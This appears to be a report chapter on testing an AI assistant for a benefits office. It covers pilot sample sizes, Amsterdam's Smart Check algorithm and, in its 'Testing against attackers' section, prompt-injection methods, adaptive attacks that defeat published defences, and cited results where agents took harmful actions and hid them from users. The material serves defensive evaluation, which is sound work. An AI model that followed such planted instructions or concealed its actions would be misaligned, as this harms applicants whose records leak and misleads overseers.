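To test the assistant on current documents as well as old ones, the office can run it on live applications while caseworkers decide them as usual, without seeing its proposals. Reviewers then compare the assistant's proposals with the caseworkers' decisions. When the two agree, they share any mistake, so it doesn't affect the difference between their error rates. Reviewers can therefore concentrate on the disagreements and check a small random sample of the agreements to estimate the shared errors. If they find that a caseworker wrongly refused someone, the office should correct the decision.

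A silent run does applicants little harm, but it tests the assistant alone, and the office plans to use it with a caseworker. Suppose the assistant wrongly proposes refusal in 2% of cases. If caseworkers catch four out of five of these mistakes, the final rate is 0.4%, as the office hopes. If they are busy and catch only three out of five, it is 0.8%, or 1,600 wrongful refusals a year, which is worse than today. The silent run would give the same results in both cases. Only a *pilot*, in which caseworkers use the assistant on some real applications, can show which rate to expect.

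### How many cases a pilot needs

The office should assign applications at random, some to caseworkers with the assistant and the others to present practice. A comparison of this spring with last spring would also pick up changes in the rules, the staff and the applicants. The number of cases needed in each arm is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is the present rate of wrongful refusals and p₂ is the rate with the assistant. The 1.96 sets the level at 5%, so that if the two rates were really the same, the office would wrongly announce a difference only one time in 20. The 0.84 sets the *power* at 80%, so that if the rates really are 0.6% and 0.4%, the office has an 80% chance of detecting it. Putting in the numbers:

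n = 7.85 × (0.005964 + 0.003984) / 0.002² ≈ 19,500

The pilot needs about 39,000 applications in total, which is how many the office receives in ten weeks. If only a tenth of applications entered the pilot, it would last almost two years. It needs so many because wrongful refusals are rare and the expected improvement is only two in a thousand. Halving that improvement would roughly quadruple the number of applications needed.

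| Cases in each arm | Wrongful refusals expected, present practice | Wrongful refusals expected, with assistant | Chance of detecting the improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 5 | 3 | About 8% |
| 5,000 | 30 | 20 | About 29% |
| 10,000 | 60 | 40 | About 52% |
| 19,500 | 117 | 78 | About 80% |

With 800 cases in each arm, there is also about a one-in-three chance that the assistant's arm will have at least as many wrongful refusals as the other, even though the assistant is better. A small pilot can still reveal crashes, confusing screens and disastrous error rates. But finding no increase in wrongful refusals doesn't show that the assistant causes none, because most small pilots would find no increase whatever the assistant did.

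Medical researchers have the same difficulty. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of 9,691 patients at 16 Kenyan clinics, where some clinicians had help from a language model. Experts rated the assisted clinicians' notes and treatment plans more highly, but treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of those clinicians' patients, against 2.0% of the others. After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, the researchers estimated that the model cut the odds of failure by 23%, with a plausible range from a 45% cut to an 8% increase. They concluded that the help was safe but could not show that it reduced treatment failures. The medical reference service epocrates reports that detecting a modest benefit in such a setting would take more than 100,000 patients.

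The office could save time by measuring something more common. If the assistant cut misread incomes from 3% to 2%, about 3,800 cases in each arm would be enough to detect the change. The Kenyan result is a reason not to rely on this measure alone, since better paperwork did not produce a measurable benefit for patients. Agweyu and colleagues also randomised clinicians instead of patients, because a clinician who used the model for one patient could carry its advice over to the next. Caseworkers might also carry advice between cases. But one caseworker's decisions tend to resemble each other, so an office that randomised caseworkers would need more than 19,500 cases in each arm.

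A pilot also needs a limit on the harm it may do. At the present rate, 5,000 applications would contain about 30 wrongful refusals. The office could agree beforehand to pause the pilot if reviewers found 45 in the assistant's first 5,000. If the assistant were no worse than present practice, the chance of finding that many would be less than 1 in 100.

### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair algorithm

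Amsterdam took most of these steps, and its pilot still failed. From 2019 the city developed Smart Check, a model that picked out welfare applications for investigation. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) explains that the aim was to protect people from debt, since anyone who receives too much has to repay the excess. Caseworkers already did this screening, and more than half of the resulting investigations found no wrongdoing. Investigations can themselves be harmful, because officials may demand bank records, summon applicants or visit their homes unannounced, and payments may arrive late.

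Amsterdam took precautions with Smart Check, its model for screening welfare applications, that many governments skip. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an MIT Technology Review story, describes a model with 15 inputs, such as assets and earlier benefits, designed so that people could see how it reached each score. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and avoided postcodes because they can stand in for ethnicity. The city tested the model for bias and consulted its data protection officer and the consulting firm Deloitte, among others. Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the city's public entry for the model, lists assessments of its effects on privacy and human rights. It also describes a process in which three employees handled a flagged application in turn before the city decided it, and training to stop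 staff from trusting the model too much.

The city also consulted its Participation Council, a 15-member committee that included benefit recipients and their advocates. The council's comments led the developers to drop some inputs, including age. In March 2022 the council nevertheless called for an end to the experiment, arguing that using the algorithm was disproportionate when only around 3% of applications were fraudulent, but the city continued the experiment.

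For its first bias test, the city ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and staff reinvestigated the flagged ones without consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* found that the model wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship 30% more often than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men 14% more often than women. The city then tested its caseworkers for bias too, which is rare. They had the opposite bias, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often.

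Whether the model was unfair, and to whom, depended on the measure. Lighthouse Reports gives four for the original model:

| Measure | What it counts | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | Share of the group that the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False discovery rate | Share of flagged people who needed no investigation | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| False positive share | Share of the whole group that the model wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
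| False positive rate | Share of people needing no investigation whom the model flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The false discovery rate was worse for Dutch applicants, and the other three measures were worse for non-Dutch applicants. The city chose the false positive share because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

To even out that burden, the developers reweighted the training data. Among past applicants who had merited investigation, they gave more weight to those with Western nationalities and less to those with non-Western ones, and they did the reverse among applicants who had not merited it. The model then had less reason to associate errors with characteristics common among non-Western applicants. The gap in the false positive share almost disappeared, and in internal tests the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

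The gap in the false discovery rate grew. This can happen because a group's false positive share equals the share flagged multiplied by the false discovery rate. If the model still flagged 53.0% of non-Dutch applicants, their false discovery rate would have to fall to about 26% to bring their false positive share down to the Dutch 13.7%. Their false discovery rate was already below the Dutch rate of 39.6%, so that gap would widen. When groups differ in how often they merit investigation, no imperfect model can close all the gaps, but a more accurate one can narrow several at once. Lighthouse Reports therefore slightly overstates the problem when it calls such a trade-off inevitable.

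The city piloted the reweighted model in the spring and summer of 2023, on nearly 1,600 applications. It flagged more people than caseworkers had, although the city had built it to flag fewer, and it was no better at finding applications that merited investigation. The bias had also changed direction, and the model now wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than others. Lighthouse Reports found that it also wrongly flagged parents more often, which the city had not checked for, and that reweighting had widened this gap.

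The training data, which consisted of 3,400 past investigations, is probably part of the explanation. Staff had labelled more than half of those cases "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice. The labelling was also subjective. Lighthouse Reports thinks a higher threshold for flagging would have reduced the excess investigations, but it has no such simple explanation for the reversed bias.

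Some of the reversal may have been chance. Suppose, for illustration, that half of the 1,600 applicants were women and that the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men. A 22% higher rate for women would then mean about 98 women wrongly flagged and 80 men, and chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six. If the model wrongly flagged 20% of the men, chance would be a much less likely explanation. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" say that the model was not discriminating, and wanted about 12 more months to test and refine it.

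The pilot's design made the results harder to interpret. The Pulitzer Center story describes a human reviewing the same applications as the model, but Lighthouse Reports writes that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could no longer compare the two. The public register mentions an enforcement employee who checked the model's label, which may explain why the accounts differ. But an employee who already knows the model's answer doesn't provide an independent comparison. The city could have had one by keeping a random share of applications under the old process.

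In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot. He later explained that continuing with such bias would have been very hard to justify. By then the city had spent an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. The decision seems right even if the evidence of bias was weak, because the model had shown no gain in accuracy that could justify the risk. But the city went back to caseworkers whose bias it had measured, and it has repeatedly postponed a promised report on human bias in the welfare process. Dropping an algorithm leaves the existing process in place, so it still matters how the two compare.

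### A trial that supported deployment

Breast screening is a more encouraging case. HealthDay (2026) reports that researchers in Sweden randomly assigned 105,934 women to have their mammograms read with AI support or by standard double reading without AI. They counted *interval cancers*, which doctors discover between screening rounds after a woman has had a clear result. An interval cancer harms a person, as a wrongful refusal does, whereas a test on stored images would have measured only how well the software reads them.

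epocrates' *AI-assisted mammography matches standard double reading in major screening trial* (2026) gives 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. That is roughly 82 cancers against 93. The plausible range runs from 35% fewer with AI to 18% more, so the researchers did not show that AI reduced interval cancers. They had set out to show that it was not worse by more than a margin, which is called *non-inferiority*, and they succeeded. Screening with AI also detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it. For that screening programme, this is good evidence in favour of using AI. A programme with different scanners, software or staff would still have to check its own results.

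The benefits office could use the same approach if its main reason for buying the assistant were shorter waits. It might accept the assistant if wrongful refusals rose by no more than a margin of 0.1 percentage points. If the true rate of wrongful refusals were 0.6% under present practice and 0.4% with the assistant, showing that any rise is within this margin would take about 8,700 cases in each arm, instead of the 19,500 needed to show that the assistant is better. If the assistant were only as good as present practice, the test would need about 94,000 cases in each arm. Choosing the margin is a moral decision, because 0.1 percentage points means up to 200 more families wrongly refused each year, and the office would have to justify that to them.

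### What a pass leaves open

A test can't reveal a harm it doesn't measure. Amsterdam's bias tests covered nationality and gender but not parenthood, and an outside newsroom found the omission. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned that a model might treat migrants fairly on average and still discriminate against migrant women, or against migrant women in certain neighbourhoods. Each added characteristic leaves fewer people in each group, so even in a pilot of 39,000 cases the groups soon become too small to compare.

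Test results also go out of date. NIST describes evaluation results as time-bound, and ISO/IEC's *Verification and validation analysis of AI systems* (2025), a draft standard, lists software updates and changing surroundings among the reasons to repeat checks. The benefits office might start receiving redesigned payslips from a large employer. Caseworkers may also check the assistant's proposals carefully during a pilot because they know reviewers are watching, then become less careful after six months of mostly correct proposals. The office therefore has to keep monitoring the assistant after launch.

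The office also cannot learn from passing a fairness test whether it chose the right measure. Suppose that 90% of applicants in one group and 50% in another are entitled to benefits, and that the office wrongly refuses 0.5% of all applicants in each group. The groups are equal by Amsterdam's measure, but an entitled person has a 0.56% chance of being wrongly refused in the first group and a 1% chance in the second. An entitled person in the second group has a good argument that the office should have counted only entitled people. The Digital Transformation Agency recommends consulting affected people about the definition of fairness, recording the reasons for it and being willing to revisit it.

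Amsterdam's Participation Council made the more basic objection that the city should not run such an experiment on welfare applicants at all. A larger pilot with equal error rates on every measure would not have resolved that objection.

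## Testing against attackers

The office would learn little about attacks from even a large pilot. If the office is right to expect 200 attempts a year, a pilot of 39,000 applications would include about 39 attempts, and half of those would go to caseworkers working without the assistant. Staff might not recognise the other attempts as attacks, and few of those attempts would show what a fraud group could do after months of practice. To find that out before launch, the office has to pay people to attack the assistant.

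### Planning the attack

Testers need to know whom they are imitating and when they have won. The office can take a row of its threat model and add a budget and a definition of success. For the data thief, an invented plan might look like this:

| Part of the plan | For the data thief |
|---|---|
| Goal | Make the assistant request the record of someone other than the applicant |
| Access | The upload page, without a caseworker's account |
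| Knowledge | A full description of the assistant's instructions, filters and permissions |
| Budget | Three testers for ten days, with 600 attempts between them |
| Success | The log shows a request for another person's record, even if the database rejects it |

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) divides black-box attackers into those who see the probabilities behind each answer and those who see only the answer. A thief at the upload page wouldn't see even the answer, because the assistant's proposals go to caseworkers, so the third row may look too generous to the attacker. But the thief could practise on a rented model and learn about the filter from another office that bought it. Security researchers therefore usually assume that the attacker knows the design.

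They also tend to assume a large budget. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken at all, not what resources that would take. The office also needs to know the resources required, to judge whether an attack would be worthwhile for an attacker, so its testers should record how many attempts and hours they needed for their first success.

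Changing what counts as a successful attack can double or halve the measured success rate. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) analysed a public competition in which most attacks counted only if the AI agent took a harmful action and then hid it from the user. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, about 16% of attempts made the agent take the harmful action, and 8.5% also made it hide the action. The rate that counts only hidden actions suits the fraud group, because a caseworker who notices something odd can stop the payment. For the data thief, the office should use the rate that counts all harmful actions, because noticing a leak doesn't bring the record back.

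The choice of denominator can also change the success rate. Participants in that competition could try an attack privately as often as they liked before submitting it to the judges. Their 8,648 successes were 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of submissions. An assessor should ask which denominator a vendor used for its published success rate.

Someone also has to judge whether each attempt succeeded. Ordinary code can check the log for a request, but it is harder to decide whether a letter unfairly swayed a proposal, and testers often leave such decisions to another AI model. Nasr and colleagues warn that these models can be fooled too, and checked all their successful attacks by hand.

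### Known attacks and attackers who adapt

The easiest test is to run a fixed set of attacks that have worked before. The office can do this overnight and repeat it after every update to see whether an old weakness has returned. But the vendor may have trained the assistant on those attacks, and a fixed set doesn't test it against an adaptive attacker, who will write a different letter if the first one fails.

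To find out how much this matters, Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences, most of which had originally reported success rates near zero. Their automated attacks repeated four steps:

1. A program proposes some attack texts.
2. It runs them against the defended model and scores how close each came to the goal.
3. It keeps the best ones.
4. It uses them to improve its next proposals.

Some of the programs learned by trial and error which texts scored highly, and others made new texts from the best earlier ones. The researchers also held an online competition in which more than 500 people wrote attacks by hand. For each defence, the researchers chose the method they thought most likely to succeed.

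| Defence | How it works | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks off trusted text from the rest | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Screen text with a separate detector | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Screens text with a separate detector | 71% |
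| MELON | Runs the model a second time with a harmless request and compares its actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the defence |

On a fixed set of attacks, the first two defences had let through as little as 1%, and MetaSecAlign 2%. MELON's two figures show roughly how much secrecy helped. MELON relied on attackers not knowing about the second run. An attacker who did know added a sentence telling the model to ignore the planted instructions if it was only summarising, so the second run looked harmless. Keeping the method secret had lowered the success rate by 19 percentage points, but three in four attacks still succeeded.

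Many of the texts that got past the detectors looked like routine office messages. One claimed that a new company policy required staff to log every calendar change by deleting a particular file. A benefits office receives plenty of honest letters that cite rules and procedures, so a stricter detector would flag more of them by mistake.

People still did better than programs. On a selected group of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while the human participants together succeeded in all of them. That human result combines the attempts of 500 people, so the three testers the office will hire may not match it.

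A real thief would probably succeed less often than these attackers, who had large computing budgets and in some tests could see the detector's confidence score after each try. The researchers tested the defences on different tasks, so their figures can't be used to rank the defences. None of the 12 defences was a permission limit or a design like CaMeL, which restrict what a fooled model can do. The study is therefore a reason to distrust low attack success rates measured on fixed sets of attacks, but not a reason to drop those restrictions. Nasr and colleagues still recommend detectors for stopping unskilled attackers.

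### Two public competitions

Competitions with prize money can attract far more attackers than an office could hire. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) describes one that the security company Gray Swan held in March and April 2025. Almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes and made 1.8 million attempts to get AI agents to break their own rules. The agents ran on 22 leading models in 44 simulated workplaces with simulated tools, and participants didn't know which model they were attacking. In one scenario, they had to make an AI medical assistant disclose another patient's records, which is very close to what the benefits office fears.

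More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, about 3.4% of the total, and every model failed at least once on every kind of task. Attacks typed directly to the agent succeeded in an average of 5.7% of sessions, compared with 27.1% when participants hid their instructions in material the agent was reading. An applicant to the benefits office can only attack by hiding instructions in this way.

Zou and colleagues then selected 4,700 of the successful attacks and ran them against 19 models. With one try per task, the models broke their rules on 20% to 60% of the tasks, and with ten tries most models failed on nearly all of them. The rates were bound to be high because the test used only attacks that had already worked. But larger and more capable models were not reliably safer, so the office can't buy the most capable model and assume it will resist attack.

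The competition that Dziemian and colleagues analysed followed in late 2025, with 464 participants, 13 models and about 272,000 attempts, all using hidden instructions. Success rates ran from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The two competitions alone don't show how much of the drop from 27.1% came from better models, because the later one used different scenarios, usually required attackers to hide what they had done, and calculated success rates per attempt.

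Attackers kept succeeding at a fairly steady rate throughout the competition, even against the strongest models, so they had not run out of ideas when it closed. One participant found a text that presents the conversation as a simulation with a control panel. With small changes, it worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. A hired team of three could easily have nobody who would think of it.

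### Rates for current models

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) includes results on 1,804 attacks that Gray Swan chose from its competitions. An attacker with 15 tries succeeded 1.0% of the time against Fable 5.1. Among other companies' models, the success rate was 9.2% for the best and between 24% and 53% for most of the others.

Those attacks were fixed in advance. For coding tasks, Gray Swan also used an automated attacker called Shade, which it had trained on the same 40 scenarios that it then used for the test. It later trained a stronger version for longer and on more varied attacks. Each version made 200 attempts per scenario:

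| Model | Earlier Shade | Stronger Shade | Stronger Shade, with extra safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% | 15.76% |

The success rate against Opus 5 rose from 2.68% to 90.93% in the stronger test, although the model and the scenarios were the same. Anthropic calls this test highly permissive because real attackers can't practise on the exact tasks they will meet, and repeated attempts make them easier to detect. That is a fair objection to treating 90.93% as a forecast, but it also applies to 2.68%, because the earlier attacker had trained on those scenarios too.

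The Fable 5.1 row can also mislead an assessor because an older model, Opus 4.8, answered many of the requests. A filter sends it any request that it suspects involves hacking. In the stronger test this happened to about 64% of requests, and every successful attack came through Opus 4.8. No attack succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. An office that buys an assistant sold as running on Fable 5.1 should therefore ask which other models may answer in its place, and have them tested too.

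*FrontierBreach*, by the security company PromptArmor, tests models on tasks closer to office work, such as analysing a bond portfolio. Attackers with five tries succeeded in 2.4% of cases against Gemini 4 Carbon, 7.6% against OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 10.0% against Claude Fable 5.2. The margins of error are about 2 to 4 percentage points, so the test can't show which of the last two is more resistant. PromptArmor sells protection against such attacks and so has a reason to design a hard test, but that bias would affect the success rates more than the ranking of the models.

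To see how far rates have fallen, it is best to compare an older and a newer model on the same attacks:

| Test | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan's fixed attacks, 15 tries | Fable 5: 6.5% | Fable 5.1: 1.0% |
| FrontierBreach, 5 tries | GPT-5.6 Sol: 33.3% | GPT-6 Astra: 7.6% |
| FrontierBreach, 5 tries | Grok 4.5: 91.4% | Grok 4.7: 33.3% |
| FrontierBreach, 5 tries | Kimi K3: 31.4% | Kimi K3.1 Pro: 50.0% |
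| Dziemian and colleagues' fixed attacks, 1 try | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 45% | Gemini 3 Pro: 16% |

In four of the five comparisons, the rate fell by between 64% and 85%. The Gemini drop is probably exaggerated, because some of the attacks were written for the older model and Gemini 3 Pro wasn't in the competition. The newer version of Kimi did worse than the older one, so an office can't assume that an upgrade is safer.

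Safeguards around the model have also made attacks much less successful. VentureBeat reported that attacks on Anthropic's browser agent succeeded in 31.5% of attempts with Opus 4.8 in May 2026, and in 0.5% with the safeguards on. All of these reductions were measured against attacks that already existed, and the Shade results are a warning that attackers improve too.

### The arithmetic of clean tests and repeated tries

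Suppose the office's testers make 300 attempts and none succeeds. By the 3/n rule from the ordinary tests, the true success rate could still be as high as 1%. The rule comes from the chance that n independent attempts all fail when each succeeds with probability p:

(1 − p)ⁿ

This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

If each attempt had a 1% chance of success, the office would have an 87% chance of at least one successful attack in a year with 200 attempts. Detection would match the permission limit at a success rate of 0.04%, and to support that rate the testers would need 7,500 attempts without a success.

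The same formula covers persistent attackers. The chance of at least one success in n independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With a rate of 2% per attempt, this grows quickly:

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 10 | 18% |
| 50 | 64% |
| 200 | 98% |

Real attempts are rarely independent. The 300 clean attempts might consist of six tricks, each in 50 wordings. If each trick works either in every wording or in none, the office has really run six trials, and up to 39% of such tricks could still work. Dependence can also make the formula overestimate the risk from repeated attempts. VentureBeat reported that a single attack on Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model was operating a computer screen. At that rate, independent attempts would almost certainly produce a success within 30 tries, but the reported chance of at least one success was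 only 78.6% after 200. The attack probably failed every time in some scenarios and succeeded quickly in others. The office should ask for results for each scenario, because an average would hide the scenarios in which the defences always fail.

Neither formula limits the success rate of a new kind of attack, because both describe only further attempts of the sort already tested. The earlier version of Shade made 8,000 attempts on Opus 5, which would normally be enough to estimate its 2.68% success rate to within about 0.4 percentage points. The stronger version's rate was 90.93%. More attempts by the earlier version would have made the 2.68% estimate more precise, but no closer to the stronger version's rate.

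Finding no successful attacks can also mean that the attacker was weak. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) describes two published automated attackers that learn from their successes. Against leading models they had no successes, and so had nothing to learn from. OpenAI has reported breaking such models with its own attacker, so the two attackers' failure was better evidence of their weakness than of the models' security. The office can check its testers by first having them attack a version of the assistant that uses an older model and has its filters turned off. If they can't break that version, their failure to break the real assistant is very weak evidence that it is secure.

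Anthropic's browser test has several of these problems. With the strongest safeguards on, none of 1,100 attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded, so the 3/n rule gives an upper limit of 0.27% on the success rate. But the attempts were grouped, ten to each of 110 environments, and the attacks were first developed against an older model, Opus 4.7. The result is good evidence that those attacks no longer work. An attacker who started from Fable 5.1 and its safeguards might do better.

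Recent models often suspect that they are being tested. Developers have published little about how this suspicion changes the models' behaviour, as cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. Good behaviour in a test is therefore weaker evidence of good behaviour in use.

### From the test to the office

Suppose 12 of the 600 attempts in the office's plan succeed. That is a rate of 2%, with a plausible range from about 1% to 3.5%, and it matches the rate the office had assumed for detection. The earlier estimates of 2,000 exposed records a year without the permission limit and 4 with it would then stand.

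Those estimates assume that the attempts reaching the office are like the testers' attempts. But the testers' 600 include every clumsy first draft, which a thief with a rented model would never upload. When Dziemian and colleagues repeated successful attacks on the stronger models, at least half worked again on the same model. The 44 attacks they had selected against Opus 4.5 also worked on the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. If half of what arrives at the office works, the estimate changes a great deal:

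| What the 200 attempts are | Success rate | Records exposed without the limit | Records exposed with the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| First drafts, like the testers' | 2% | 2,000 | 4 |
| Attacks that already worked elsewhere | 50% | 50,000 | 100 |

The second row is probably too high, because a thief at home doesn't have the office's filters or its exact instructions. But the office has no test result showing where between the rows the actual figure will fall. With the permission limit, the figure would be between 4 and 100 records, and the office could accept that uncertainty.

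Other differences can make the estimate too high or too low. Dziemian and colleagues let attackers see the whole conversation and the exact action they had to cause, and call their rates an upper bound for attacks made in a single turn. They didn't study attackers who adapt to the agent's reply, but a fraudster who gets a letter asking for more documents can write back. Staff may also notice a series of strange applications and block the sender, which few laboratory tests account for.

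Attack success rates also don't carry over well from one kind of work to another. Single attacks on Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time when it was operating a screen, but all 200 attempts failed in a restricted coding task. In Dziemian and colleagues' competition, agents that used tools such as email or medical records were easier to attack than those in the other settings. In Anthropic's later test of Fable 5.1 on attacks from such competitions, tool-using agents were the hardest to attack. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes low failure rates for attacks typed directly to GPT-5.6, but higher ones for attacks that came through tools and outside content. The office should start from a test in which an agent reads strangers' documents and looks up records, and give little weight to a chatbot's score.

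Even a carefully chosen test leaves out some features of the real system. Thapa and colleagues note that researchers often assume a controlled test environment, a model they can inspect and an attacker with known limits. Operators have old systems, components they can't inspect and no chance to stop work while they investigate. At the benefits office, that might mean a records database from 2009 that handles an unusual name differently from the test copy, or a vendor that changes a filter. The closer the test copy is to the real system, the less the office has to guess, so the testers should attack the complete assistant with made-up applicants and records.

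### What a good result supports

After its test, the office could truthfully write: "In March, three testers who knew the design made 600 attempts over ten days to get version 4 of the assistant to request a stranger's record, and 12 succeeded." It could not shorten this to "the assistant is 98% secure", because the testers didn't try to obtain false payments or pose as a dishonest caseworker, and they didn't have the months that a fraud group would have. The office needs to test each of these separately or say openly that nobody has. A few days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a similar caution about its alignment tests, noting that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

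The claim also needs an expiry date. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, lists six rounds of Gray Swan's hidden-instruction competition between late 2025 and August 2026, four of them from April onwards. With new attacks appearing at that pace, the office might accept its result for six months at most. The result should expire sooner if the vendor changes the model, a filter or a permission, or if someone publishes an attack that works on similar assistants. Rerunning the old attacks every week would catch returning weaknesses, but only a new test with new attackers should extend the expiry date.

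## Weighing the remaining risk against the benefits

Suppose the benefits office's tests turn out as it hoped. With the assistant, it expects to wrongly refuse 800 applications a year instead of 1,200. With both the detector and the permission limit in place, it expects attackers to expose 4 records a year, based on 200 attempts, a 2% success rate and one record per success. The office can't determine from the tests alone whether preventing 400 wrongful refusals is worth exposing 4 records. It also needs a decision rule, and the rules in common use can lead to different decisions about the same assistant.

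### Subtracting expected harm from expected benefit

The most obvious rule is to go ahead if the expected benefit is larger than the expected harm:

net benefit = Σ P(b) × v(b) − Σ P(h) × s(h)

Here P is the probability of each benefit b or harm h, v is the value of the benefit, and s is the severity of the harm. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) calls the second sum the expected risk.

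The formula only works if benefits and harms have the same unit. The office can use one wrongful refusal as its unit. If exposing a record is w times as bad as wrongly refusing an application, the sum for a year is

net benefit = 400 − 4w

An exposure would therefore cancel the gain only if it were 100 times as bad as a wrongful refusal. The office only has to decide whether w could plausibly be as high as 100, not find its exact value.

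The office could instead price everything in money. Gasiola and colleagues mention a case in which an EU court ordered the European Commission to pay €400 to someone whose personal data it had unlawfully transferred outside the EU. At that price, 4 exposures cost €1,600 a year, and the assistant would be worth using if preventing a wrongful refusal were worth more than €4. But the court set that amount for one unlawful transfer, and the harm would be much greater if a violent ex-partner got someone's address. The Commission said in its impact assessment for the AI Act that it could not put a monetary value on the effects on fundamental rights. Gasiola and colleagues suggest ranking harms by severity where nobody can price them. The office could probably rank a wrongful refusal above the leak of an ordinary file, but it still wouldn't know how many leaks are as bad as one refusal.

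The break-even figure of 100 also leaves less margin than it appears to, because w depends on whose records the attackers reach. Once the permission limit deters most data thieves, a larger share of the remaining attackers may be people like the ex-partner, who want one particular record. Suppose that most exposures are a tenth as bad as a wrongful refusal, but that exposing the address of someone in hiding is 1,000 times as bad. Then w averages about 1.1 if one exposure in 1,000 is that serious, but about 100 if one in ten is, and the gain disappears. Hiding addresses from the assistant would help more here than estimating the average more accurately.

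Gasiola and colleagues raise a related objection to expected risk. Because it multiplies severity by probability, an extremely severe harm can look minor if it is improbable enough. They favour a *severity-first* approach, in which an assessor judges severity before probability and attends to the gravest harms even if they are unlikely. The office would then first decide what it must do for the woman in hiding, before weighing the risk to her against the 400 prevented refusals, which could outweigh it.

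### No worse than present practice

The office could avoid some of these value judgements by comparing the assistant with what it does now. It would go ahead only if

harm with the assistant ≤ harm under present practice

French railway engineers apply such a rule, *globalement au moins aussi bon* ("at least as good overall"), to new transport systems. Non-inferiority tests in medical research are similar.

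If the office applies the rule to each harm separately, the assistant passes the test for wrongful refusals, with 800 compared with the caseworkers' 1,200. It may fail the test for exposed records, because no applicant's letter has ever tricked a caseworker into searching for a stranger's file. But caseworkers do put letters in the wrong envelopes, and if the assistant prevented more than 4 of those leaks a year, it would pass both tests. The office can't know whether it would until it has counted its current leaks, which few organisations do carefully.

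If the office applies the rule to the overall harm instead, it needs w again, because it has to decide how many refusals are as harmful as one exposure.

Present practice can also be a very low standard. An assistant that wrongly refused 1,190 families would pass, even if an easy change to its instructions would have prevented 300 of those refusals. And if the office lets experienced caseworkers go after the launch, the standard at the next review will be the assistant itself, with nobody left to show how well people could have done without it.

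### As low as reasonably practicable

British safety law deals with the cheap change that nobody made. Employers must reduce many risks until they are "as low as reasonably practicable", usually shortened to ALARP. The usual test comes from a court case of 1949 about a miner's death. An employer must adopt a safeguard unless its cost is grossly out of proportion to the risk it removes:

adopt the safeguard unless cost > g × value of the harm it prevents

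Ordinary cost-benefit analysis sets g at 1. Under ALARP, g is larger, so the employer has to pay for a safety measure when its cost and benefit are close.

For example, the office may need to decide whether the detector is still worth having once the permission limit is in place. The detector reduces exposures from 40 a year to 4, and preventing those 36 exposures is worth €14,400 at €400 each. Suppose, using an invented licence fee and hourly rate, that the licence costs €20,000 a year and checking flagged applications takes 363 hours at €30 an hour. The total is about €31,000, so the office would reject the detector under ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Under ALARP, it would have to use the detector if it takes "grossly" to mean three times, because €31,000 is less than three times the benefit, or €43,200.

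The decision about the permission limit is much easier. Adding the limit to the detector reduces exposures from 2,000 to 4 a year, which is worth about €800,000 annually at the same price per exposure. An office would find it very hard to justify launching with detection alone.

ALARP usually sorts risks into three bands. Some risks are too high for an organisation to run at all, some are low enough to leave alone, and the test applies to those in between. Teichmann's *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* matches these bands to the Act's categories, with prohibited uses of AI in the top band, high-risk systems, including the office's, in the middle, and minimal-risk uses in the bottom one. The top band is important because the cost test only covers the next safeguard, so without an upper limit a very dangerous system could pass once its owner could afford no further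 improvements.

There is no agreed threshold above which a cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Whether the detector is justified also depends on the number of attacks. If attempts rose a hundredfold, the detector would prevent 3,600 exposures a year, worth €1.44 million, and even ordinary cost-benefit analysis would favour it.

### Fixed limits and risk appetite

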